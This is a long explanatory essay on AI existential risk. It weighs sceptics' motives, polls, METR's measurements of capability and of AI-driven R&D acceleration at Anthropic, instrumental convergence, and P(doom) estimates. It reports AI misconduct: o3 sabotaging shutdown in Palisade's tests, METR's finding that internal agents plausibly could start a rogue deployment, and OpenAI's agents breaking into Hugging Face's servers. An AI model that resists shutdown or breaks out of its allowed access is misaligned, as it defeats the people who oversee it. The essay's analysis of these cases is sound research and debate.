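The concerns can also support each other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the harms of existing AI could make other threats to humanity worse. For instance, a society that has lost trust in its information might respond badly to a pandemic. Bender and Hinton could both support an independent examiner with legal powers, because it could check a model for both discrimination and hacking.

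### Turning the suspicion on the sceptics

People who dismiss the danger also have motives. Sacks has invested in SpaceX, which has since absorbed Elon Musk's AI company, and in Facebook, now Meta, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. Past investments don't show what he owns now, but he would probably mention them if an opponent had made them. He told CBS that political actors have an incentive to amplify fear before an election. They have an equal incentive to calm people if the government's policy is to let AI development continue.

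Rivalry with China gives officials another reason to play down the risk. Someone who believes that slowing down is impossible may find it comforting to conclude that it is also unnecessary. Sacks told CBS that China would "race ahead" if American companies paused all development. He may be right, and that is a serious objection to a pause, but it is not evidence that AI is safe. If a superintelligence would be uncontrollable, building it first would not let the United States control it.

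*Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool*, a 2018 paper by Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examines how interested parties could use doubt about superintelligence. Baum thought most scepticism at the time was honest debate, but he expected some companies to promote it for profit, as tobacco companies had promoted doubt about whether smoking causes cancer. A company can do this without dishonest scientists, by finding people who sincerely doubt the danger and helping them reach a larger audience. Baum thought this would be easy for superintelligence because the subject is so uncertain and has so many sincere sceptics.

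His forecast has turned out half right. Jensen Huang, who sells the chips, plays down the risk, but the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI call for caution. The tobacco comparison is also limited, because the tobacco industry was disputing deaths that scientists had counted. By the 1950s they could compare the death rates of smokers and non-smokers. Nobody can count deaths from superintelligence, so a person can doubt the predicted danger without ignoring data of that kind.

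Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, was harsher in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021). He adapted a definition of climate change denial to define AI risk denial as doubt that "contradicts the scientific consensus on AI risk". He wrote that researchers whose salaries, reputations and stock options depend on AI will find it hard to accept that their product may be unsafe. He also quoted Baum's suggestion that people may reject the idea of superintelligence because a machine that outperforms them would threaten their sense of self-worth.

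Yampolskiy's definition assumes what he needs to prove. Calling someone a denier makes sense only if there is a consensus to deny, and he finds one mainly among people who work on AI safety, many of whom chose that work because they were already worried. He sets aside AI researchers who disagree as "wrong experts", since knowing how to build AI doesn't make someone an expert on its safety. The distinction is reasonable, but if only worried people count as experts, the experts will always agree. He himself quotes a 2009 panel of AI researchers that was sceptical that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. He also accepts that "skepticism" is the fairer word for doubts about superintelligence, because nobody can test a system that doesn't exist.

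Pride can also lead people to believe the warnings, since a researcher may enjoy thinking that humanity's survival depends on her field. Ball makes roughly this complaint about the companies. Yampolskiy's remark about salaries applies to safety researchers too, since fewer people would fund their work if the danger were small.

### Do sceptical experts know the arguments?

Experts may disagree because some of them have never studied the case for worry. To test this, Severin Field emailed a questionnaire to 1,090 people who worked on AI or studied it at graduate level. About 10% replied. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) analysed answers from 111 people, two-thirds of them academics.

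Their opinions formed two clusters. People who saw AI as a *controllable tool* tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always switch them off, and that others overstated the catastrophic risks. People who saw it as an *uncontrollable agent* expected advanced systems to develop drives towards self-preservation and control. Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks, and 51% expected drives towards self-preservation to emerge. But 77% said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so some respondents evidently thought the risks overstated and still wanted researchers to take them seriously.

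Many respondents did not know the safety literature. 21% knew the idea of instrumental convergence well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Respondents who were more familiar with the literature tended to be more concerned. Among those who knew the term *scalable oversight*, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

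Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. His data support this only weakly. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that people overstate the risks was −0.23, which means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that belief. Causation could also run the other way, because worried people have more reason to read about safety. Field recruited most of the safety researchers in his sample through the AI safety fellowship that funded his work, and these researchers were bound to be both familiar with the concept and concerned about the risks.

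Field also gave each participant a short text to read, in most cases a warning about AI or technology, and then repeated his questions. Opinions barely changed. Five minutes of reading is a weak test, but opinions would probably have changed somewhat more if ignorance were the main obstacle. The most concerned participants knew slightly less about practical machine learning than the others, so both sides had gaps in their knowledge. Field published the survey well before the break-ins of 2026, which may have changed some minds.

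### Has opinion split by party?

Party loyalty may not explain many of the dismissals, because Republicans don't seem to have followed Trump in calling the danger a hoax. Polls since September 2026 show a gap between the parties, but it is smaller than his posts might suggest.

Politico polled 2,064 adults between 13 and 15 September, the days around those posts. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks the answers down by 2024 vote. On each side, 17% thought that AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, and the sides differed more on whether to pause. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October poll for ABC News and the Washington Post. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing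 too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers another by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a comparison over time.

| Question | Democrats, liberals or voters on the left | Republicans, conservatives or voters on the right |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, 2023 (YouGov) | 42% | 45% |
| The same, September 2026 (YouGov) | 61% | 44% |
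| AI is at least a moderate risk to humanity's survival (Politico) | 72% | 61% |
| Development should pause (Politico) | 58% | 44% |
| High risk of human extinction (ABC/Post) | 40% | 24% |
| AI is developing too fast (AP-NORC) | About 75% | About 50% |

YouGov's figures, the most revealing, show that conservatives were about as worried in 2026 as in 2023, so the gap opened because liberals became more worried. Conservatives therefore don't seem to have dropped their fears because Trump told them to. Their worry may have risen in between and fallen back after his posts, but two surveys aren't enough to tell. The surveys also don't explain why liberals became more worried. Some may have reacted to the break-ins, others to Trump's friendliness with the industry.

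The parties disagree more about what to do. In the AP-NORC poll, most members of both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control, but Republicans cared more about competing with China. Neither party has gained much from the issue, since about four in ten Americans trust neither on AI.

The share of people who seem frightened also depends heavily on the question. Only 33% in the ABC poll said the risk of extinction was high, while *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 73% were concerned about a threat to human survival. Someone who thinks extinction is unlikely but worrying could say no to ABC's question and yes to Quinnipiac's. More people in the ABC poll saw a high risk of hacking (73%) or widespread job losses (65%) than of extinction, so a month of headlines about the end of humanity had evidently not made them forget nearer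 dangers.

### How much to discount a witness

A motive matters most when people have to take somebody's word. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a listener gives a danger a 10% chance of being real, and an expert then warns about it. An expert with nothing to gain might have an 80% chance of giving the warning if the danger is real and a 10% chance if it is not. Since the warning is eight times as likely if the danger is real, the listener's odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9, a probability of about 47%.

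Now suppose the expert profits from alarm and would give the warning 90% of the time if the danger is real and 60% of the time if it is not. Her warning is then only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so the listener's probability rises to about 14%. Her motive removes most of the warning's value as evidence, but the warning would be evidence of safety only if she were more likely to give it when there was no danger.

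The same calculation applies to reassurance. If an investor would call AI safe whether or not it was, his saying so should hardly change anyone's mind. A hundred employees of one company provide less evidence than a hundred independent witnesses, because they share an employer and many of the same beliefs. People who speak against their own interest deserve more weight, but they can still be wrong. Coxon's lost shares are good evidence that he believes what he says, but much weaker evidence that he can predict what will happen by the end of the decade.

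An argument doesn't depend on anyone's word in this way. If Pinker's reasoning about testing has a false premise, the premise is false whether he wrote it from conviction or from dislike of his critics. Instrumental convergence would be no less plausible if everyone who taught it were paid by Anthropic. Rejecting either argument because of who proposed it, without finding a flaw in it, is an *ad hominem* fallacy.

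Motives are no reason to doubt an event that outsiders have checked, but they can affect which events people hear about. A company may publish its most dramatic test and leave out ten dull ones, or disclose only some of its agents' escapes, as California alleges OpenAI did. Suspicion is useful here because it helps people work out which records to ask for. A reader who thinks Amodei has a commercial motive can give little weight to his forecast about the internet, but still has to explain the intruders that Hugging Face found on its own servers before it knew whose they were.

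## Does growing capability justify concern before there is proof?

OpenAI's agents showed in July that AI can break into a company, but no AI has come close to causing a catastrophe. People who want strong precautions now point out that AI is quickly becoming more capable, and that some of its abilities are dangerous because people can misuse them or a system may use them in ways nobody intended. They argue that good safeguards take years to build, so people who wait for proof that AI can cause a catastrophe may start too late.

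The argument can hold even if a catastrophe is unlikely, but it depends on how fast AI is improving, which researchers have measured in several ways. How much weight an uncertain danger deserves is a separate question.

### What the measurements show

METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts. It was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026. The horizon grew about 270-fold in three years, doubling about every four and a half months.

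METR can't tell how far above 16 hours Mythos Preview scored, because it has too few tasks that long. Its attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June gave no reliable figure. The tasks also come mostly from software work, where a computer can usually check the answer, so they are a poor guide to how well a model would run a hospital ward.

Success half the time is also a low standard for most jobs. METR first put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours and 49 minutes for a 50% success rate, but at 27 minutes for an 80% success rate, about the same as for older models, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Employers need the higher reliability, but a criminal may not, because he can try again. If each attempt at a break-in has a 50% chance of success and the attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 99.9% chance that at least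 one works. The real chance is lower because attempts by the same model often fail for the same reason, but unreliability is still less of an obstacle to criminals than to employers.

AI scores have risen even more steeply in mathematics. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level problems that Epoch AI collected from mathematicians. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because in the meantime Epoch AI had corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 to 43 problems. But the corrections explain little of the gain. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the best model of July 2025 would have solved only about 9% of the others.

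The UK's AI Security Institute tests how well AI models can hack, a skill that is dangerous in itself. In early 2024, the models it tested completed about one in ten apprentice-level tasks, and by late 2025 they completed about half. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the institute's simulated attack on a company network, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. It succeeded in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview could get through a well-guarded one.

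In 2019 Pinker wrote that AI succeeded only at problems for which "no stepwise, hierarchical, or abstract reasoning is necessary". That no longer describes systems that solve research mathematics or carry out a 32-step attack. He wrote in the same sentence that AI did well where "the metric for success is immediate and precise", and this has held up better. The fastest gains have still come in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the work. There is strong evidence that AI is improving quickly at such tasks, but much less evidence for work that is hard to check.

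### Forecasts that were too low

Many experts did not expect AI to improve so quickly. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged for professional forecasters to predict how well AI would do on MATH, a set of competition math problems, by June 2022. They expected a score of about 13%, but the best model scored 50%. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists gave a 9% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, put the chance at 2%. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal-standard results in July 2025.

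Pinker underestimated progress too. Alexander recalls a 2022 debate in which Pinker guessed that larger models would not overcome the failures of GPT-3, which could not reliably add one trophy to two. GPT-4 solved such problems easily. In 2023 Pinker pointed to another simple failure and wrote of AI, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Alexander picked these examples to embarrass Pinker, but Pinker did make both predictions, and they were wrong.

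Forecasts have also been too high. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they did. Hospitals still employ radiologists and want more of them. Hinton was predicting what would happen to a profession, while the forecasts that proved too low were mostly about test scores. Some workplaces have changed less than people expected, even after AI learned to pass the tests.

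### METR's study of Anthropic

Benchmarks compare finished models, so they can't easily show whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR's staff examined that question from inside Anthropic for their *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and concluded that the company was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

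Much of the evidence METR could publish comes from an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. METR calculated how fast Anthropic's scores rose before and after October 2025, using data that included models Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three of those models finished training between July and October 2026.

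METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that Anthropic's use of AI in research accounted for about 80% of it. If so, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI's help, instead of twice its old rate. But METR called the 80% figure very uncertain, and thought that other causes had played a large part in late 2025.

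Other estimates of the acceleration were lower. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's results under different methods, and two of Anthropic's system cards offer a comparison.

| What the estimate covers | Pace compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | At least 1.5 times |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 times |
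| Anthropic's models, including unreleased ones | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same models under other methods | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, perhaps 1.3 or 3 |

The Opus 5.5 figure is consistent with METR's, since "at least 1.5" includes 2, but it shows how much the answer depends on a few recent models. The result also depends on the starting point. In an earlier, similar analysis, Anthropic found a speed-up of 1.86 times if the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 times if it began with the next model, Opus 4.6. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

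Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR acknowledged two further reasons why its figure might be too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. METR also gave little weight to the study's most dramatic number, which came from informal polls where Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. The staff answered with little effort, and a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

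Outsiders can't settle these doubts, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the causes of the speed-up "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster" (KSL, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*). His worry is reasonable, but withholding the evidence leaves the public relying on METR's judgement. METR has at least shown that it will criticise Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) had found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion.

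### A warning line that Anthropic may have crossed

Anthropic has promised to respond to this kind of acceleration. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by the time progress reaches that threshold, the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything inside its AI development.

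In its public risk report of August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of 2. In a private version of the report, it called a factor above 2 "plausible", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), which also reports that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

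By early November, Anthropic was telling investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. She gives her reasons in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026).

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either number. If a company with full access to its own data can't tell whether it has crossed a threshold it set, a rule of waiting for proof is hard to apply even to something as measurable as the pace of research. Proof that a model could overpower its developers would be much harder to get.

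### Could the acceleration feed on itself?

*Recursive self-improvement* is the process in which AI builds a better AI, which then builds an even better one. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant, and METR understood that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. So the process has begun only in a weak sense. People disagree about whether it will speed up or fade.

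Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory takes six months to build a new generation of AI, that each generation makes research 1.5 times as fast, and that each improvement needs 1.2 times as much work as the last. The next generation then takes 6 × 1.2/1.5 = 4.8 months, and the one after that takes 3.84. Each interval is 0.8 times the one before, and all of them together add up to

6/(1 − 0.8) = 30 months

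In theory, an endless series of generations would arrive within two and a half years, but the laboratory would run short of chips, electricity or time for experiments long before that. If each improvement needed 1.5 times as much work as the last, the extra work would cancel out the faster research, and a new generation would arrive every six months. If each needed twice as much, the intervals would grow by a third each time, and progress would slow even as AI did more and more of the research.

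Whether progress accelerates to superintelligence depends on whether AI speeds up research faster than the remaining problems get harder. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will automate research soon, but only moderate evidence that this acceleration will follow. Cotra calculated that superintelligence would arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds, but called this a naive extrapolation. METR saw no serious obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident, and its view of the obstacles had changed several times during the study.

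Ramez Naam, a technologist who forecast the fall in the price of solar power, argued the sceptical side in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), before METR published. He read the scores of OpenAI's models on real research tasks as flat. He could not have seen Anthropic's unreleased models, which supplied much of METR's evidence. But his objection still has some force, because an index of well-specified tasks may rise quickly while the ability to choose a good research question hardly improves.

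Progress can also speed up for an ordinary reason, such as a new technique. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. A new technique like this may produce one large gain and then little more.

Some forecasters reacted strongly anyway. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that after METR's report Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, said AI might be able to take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause. thezvi, who is very worried himself, thought some people were going too far by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. There is good but imprecise evidence that Anthropic has sped up, but the claim that the speed-up will compound still rests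 on models like the one above, with numbers that nobody has measured well.

### Does more intelligence mean more danger?

Even very fast progress would be harmless if capable systems had no way or no reason to do damage. Pinker doubts they would have either. He calls intelligence a "contraption of gadgets" for particular problems. He argues that people who fear superintelligence confuse it with Laplace's demon, an imaginary being that knows where every particle is and can calculate the entire future. A real system has to learn about the world by interacting with it, which limits how fast it can learn.

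This is a real limit. A faster computer can't make a two-year drug trial finish in a week, and a machine can't learn what nobody has yet discovered just by reading the whole internet. But the limit is much looser in programming and mathematics, where a system can test an idea in seconds. The same is true of hacking, where an intruder usually finds out at once whether an attack has worked. Pinker's argument is therefore more reassuring about new biological weapons, which somebody would have to make and test in a laboratory, than about cyberattacks.

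Alexander replies that his argument only needs a later model to be smarter than people in the ordinary sense in which GPT-6 is smarter than GPT-3, not to know everything. He adds that abilities tend to rise together. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, researchers have found similar patterns in rats and other animals, and the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets.

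The comparison with animals is weaker than it looks. Each new AI model usually has more computing power and training than the last, so its skills could improve together without any single quality called intelligence behind them. Alexander's main point still holds, because a machine made of separate gadgets would be formidable if every gadget were better than its human equivalent. Limited knowledge doesn't limit AI to the human level either, since human experts also have limited knowledge. But Alexander is extrapolating. He concedes that progress will level off eventually, and since nobody knows where, it could level off soon.

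Pinker also argues that an AI need not share the human wish to beat rivals and gather resources. People have that wish because they evolved by competing with one another, he says, and engineers could build a mind without it. But a machine without that wish may still seek power.

### Why almost any goal favours staying switched on

Instrumental convergence is the idea that having resources and staying switched on help with nearly every goal. It goes back to a 2008 paper by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, and Nick Bostrom later named it. Stuart Russell often gives the example of a machine with the goal of fetching coffee, which it can't do if somebody switches it off first.

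A machine that could end up in any of ten situations, one of which is being switched off, must stay on to reach the other nine. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the ten, there is a nine in ten chance that the goal gives it a reason to avoid being switched off, though none of those goals includes survival. In 2021 Alex Turner and colleagues proved a much more general version of this result for idealised agents that always choose the best action.

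The proof assumes that goals are chosen at random and that the agent always takes the best action. Real models don't always do so, and developers choose goals deliberately. They can, for example, train a model to accept being switched off, which would make shutdown part of what it aims for. Turner himself has cautioned against treating the theorem as a prediction about trained networks.

Experiments give some support to the idea of instrumental convergence. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, gave models a series of simple maths problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers told it to allow the shutdown, it still sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100. The instruction prevented most of the sabotage, which is evidence against a deep wish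 to survive. But instrumental convergence requires only that a model has a task and that a shutdown would stop it from finishing, and both were true of o3.

In its first review of the risks inside AI companies, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that agents working inside these companies plausibly had "the ability and motive" to start a minimal *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that runs without human knowledge. METR reached this conclusion before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July. The attack makes the finding look sound, but the finding covers only a minimal deployment, and neither it nor the attack shows that agents could keep such a group running against people determined to shut it down.

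There is evidence that present AI systems sometimes get around limits when a task rewards them for doing so. The further claim that a much more capable system would seek enough control to threaten humanity is based on reasoning about what would be useful to such a system. Training could prevent this, but nobody yet knows how reliably.

### Capability is not the same as power

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor offer a different reason for calm. They focus more on a system's power to change the world than on its intelligence. A highly intelligent model with no access to money or machinery can do little, and people decide what access to give it. Narayanan and Kapoor have since stressed that "normal" doesn't mean harmless.

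"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of a method from the products built with it, and both from the process by which organisations adopt those products and rearrange their work. Adoption is usually slow. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electric motors, because owners first had to redesign buildings around them. Hospitals, banks and airlines move cautiously because mistakes are expensive and the law holds them responsible. On this view, a jump from 5% to 97.6% on a mathematics test doesn't bring a comparable jump in AI's effects on the world, and society has time to adapt.

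Hinton's mistake about radiologists fits this well, as does the gap between the 12-fold increase in productivity that Anthropic's staff reported and the doubling that METR estimated. If AI made 55% of a company's work twelve times as fast and left the other 45% unchanged, the whole would take about half as long. Speeding up the 55% even further would save little more time, because the other 45% would still take as long as before.

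But slow adoption protects people only from dangers that depend on adoption. AI developers use their own models as soon as they have them, so AI research can speed up long before hospitals change anything. Criminals don't wait for compliance reviews before using AI. Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to control whether an AI's skill turns into power, but OpenAI's agents gained power themselves by breaking into Hugging Face's servers.

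They could answer that the break-in was a failure of ordinary security, which companies can improve by giving each program only the access it needs. That would make such attacks rarer and smaller. The disagreement comes down to whether defenders can improve as fast as the models do, and no benchmark, including the time horizon, measures that.

### How long safeguards take

Some safeguards take years, but others take only weeks or hours. OpenAI needed 27 days to put stronger protections around GPT-6 Astra, and engineers can repair a known flaw in a sandbox within hours. Laws take much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and gained the power to enforce its rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, more than five years later. Reliable methods for reading a model's aims from its network don't exist yet, and nobody can say how long they will take to develop.

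If the time horizon kept doubling every four and a half months, it would grow about 40-fold in two years. Anyone starting a two-year safety project today would have to design it for systems far more capable than today's. Recursive self-improvement would shorten the time further, because developers would have less and less time to check each new model before using it to build the next. In Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026), Rachel Steratore, a senior researcher at the policy research organisation RAND, says the time to prepare is now.

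People who start early may prepare for the wrong thing. The Commission's 2021 draft contained no rules for general-purpose models, because it appeared a year and a half before ChatGPT and concentrated on particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications. Legislators had to add rules for systems like ChatGPT during negotiations, but because the law was already on its way through the European Parliament, this took less time than starting from nothing would have.

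## How much should a danger weigh when nobody can measure its probability?

Preparing early takes money and effort, so how much is worthwhile depends partly on how likely the danger is. Published estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity range from zero to 100%. They differ partly because people really disagree and partly because they are answering different questions.

### Estimates from 0% to 100%

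Evan Hubinger's exact words, as quoted by Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, were "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade", and "it" was AI killing all humans. On 9 September 2026 Victoria Derbyshire of the BBC's *Newsnight* asked Geoffrey Hinton whether he agreed. He replied that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", though nobody knew how to give a sensible one. He also thought it would be "very foolish" to assume a risk as low as 1%, according to NDTV's *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*

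In October Hinton told the Guardian that AI had a 10% to 20% chance of causing human extinction in the next few decades, as 凤凰网's *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026) reported. In an interview described in NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*, he gave the same range for "catastrophic harm" and called it a gut feeling. Extinction ought to be less likely than catastrophe in general, since it is only one kind of catastrophe, but Hinton doesn't claim that much precision. He told the Guardian that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen. He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning.

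Scott Alexander put the chance of extinction at 20% in June 2026, according to IT之家. In *My AI Opinions*, a blog post from that month, he gave a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge work by 2034. He also gave a 50% chance that within ten years of that point, people would no longer have a plausible way to stop an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He called this second figure "just a hand-wavey attempt to multiply some of the others".

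Researchers' estimates also depend on how the question is worded. In late 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. Some of them estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the chance that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause this outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Many respondents were evidently choosing a small round number rather than calculating one.

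Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports a December 2024 survey in which the median researcher put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 10%. A quarter of the researchers put it at 1% or less, and a quarter at 25% or more. Hanania concludes that the field can't agree on anything.

Professional forecasters don't agree either. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) compares two forecasts. Nine expert forecasters in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill most of humanity by 2200. A study of 89 superforecasters and other experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who made superforecasters famous, now helps to run the Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), in which AI systems make the forecasts. Hindustan Times' *‘0 per cent chance’* quotes the lowest estimate,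 from Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who sees no chance of AI ending the world by 2030.

| Who | When | Outcome | Stated chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans within a decade | Over 10% |
| Hinton | October 2026 | AI causes human extinction in the next few decades | 10–20% |
| Alexander | June 2026 | AI causes human extinction | 20% |
| Surveyed researchers | December 2024 | Extinction or extreme disempowerment | 10% (median) |
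| Nine expert forecasters | 2023 | An AI catastrophe kills most of humanity by 2200 | 30.5% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI kills at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2.1% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AIRO's AI forecasters | September 2026 | AI kills about a billion people by 2050 | Under 5% |
| Huang | September 2026 | AI ends the world by 2030 | 0% |

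The period each estimate covers matters as much as the percentage. Huang's zero covers only the years to 2030 and Hinton's range covers decades, so both could be close to right. Hubinger and the superforecasters disagree even after accounting for the different periods. If the risk were the same every year, Hubinger's 10% in ten years would be about 1% a year, while the superforecasters' 0.38% by 2100 would be about 0.005% a year, some 200 times lower.

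The superforecasters have the better record on politics and economics. But they made these estimates before ChatGPT came out, in a tournament where they also gave AI a 2% chance of reaching gold-medal standard in mathematics by 2025. Since they underestimated how fast AI would improve, they may also have underestimated the danger, unless their estimate was low because they believed even very capable AI would be easy to control.

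### What "10%" means without past cases

An insurer estimates a driver's chance of an accident by counting accidents among similar drivers. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) argues that nobody can do the same for extinction by AI, because nothing similar has happened. Forecasters have tried counting extinct animals, industrial revolutions and accidents that killed many people. None of these counts can show whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

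Forecasters can sometimes calculate a risk from theory, as with asteroids, whose paths follow known physics. No comparable theory covers AI, so estimates of its danger rest on personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people trust a judgement more when it includes a number.

Alex Kantrowitz makes the same complaint in Big Technology, where he calls the risk "completely unquantifiable" and says that adding a percentage only makes guesswork look mathematical. Steven Pinker wrote, in a passage that Marginal Revolution quoted, that a chain of hypotheticals "exponentiates our ignorance with each link". Suppose a disaster requires five steps, and we know only that each has a probability between 30% and 80%, given the steps before it. The probability of all five then lies between 0.3⁵ and 0.8⁵, or about 0.2% and 33%. That range includes nearly every estimate in the table.

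This is a good reason to distrust the precision of 30.5%. But ignorance about each step widens the range in both directions, so it gives no reason to think that the true figure is near the bottom.

Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* complains that most people inside AI who expect doom know very little about the fields from which they think it will come. Estimating the chance that AI will design a lethal virus, for example, requires knowledge of biology as well as programming. But neither the site nor Marcus dismisses the danger. Marcus thinks that Jacob Coxon exaggerated what AI is likely to do soon but gave a plausible account of dangerous thinking inside the companies.

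A probability that isn't based on past cases can still have a definite meaning, as a *degree of belief*. Somebody who gives a disaster a 10% chance finds it about as likely as drawing the one black ball from a bag of ten. For ordinary events, other people can check how good a forecaster is, because about one in ten of the things she puts at 10% should happen. Nobody can check a forecast of extinction that way. Tetlock usually tests forecasts by setting a deadline and waiting, which Harford calls "not wholly satisfactory" for predictions of human extinction.

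AIRO partly avoids the problem by also forecasting smaller disasters, starting at the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives. People would survive these disasters, so the forecasts can be checked. A good record on them would be some evidence that the larger forecasts are reliable, though weaker evidence if the worst danger is an AI that does nothing alarming until it is very powerful.

Even an accurate probability might not help anyone decide what to do. Harford recalls a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast how much computing power the world would want, but never asked whether people would want it in mainframes or laptops. Similarly, someone who knew that the risk from AI was exactly 7% would still not know whether to spend money on better sandboxes or on vaccines.

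### When a precaution is worth its price

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI whether or not anybody can measure the risk. One simple way to decide is to compare expected costs. Let *p* be the probability of a disaster and *L* the loss it would cause. A precaution costs *C* and removes a share *r* of the expected loss by making the disaster less likely or smaller.

Without the precaution, the expected loss is *pL*. With it, the total is *C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The precaution is worth taking if the second figure is lower, which happens when *C* is less than *prL*. Dividing by *rL* gives

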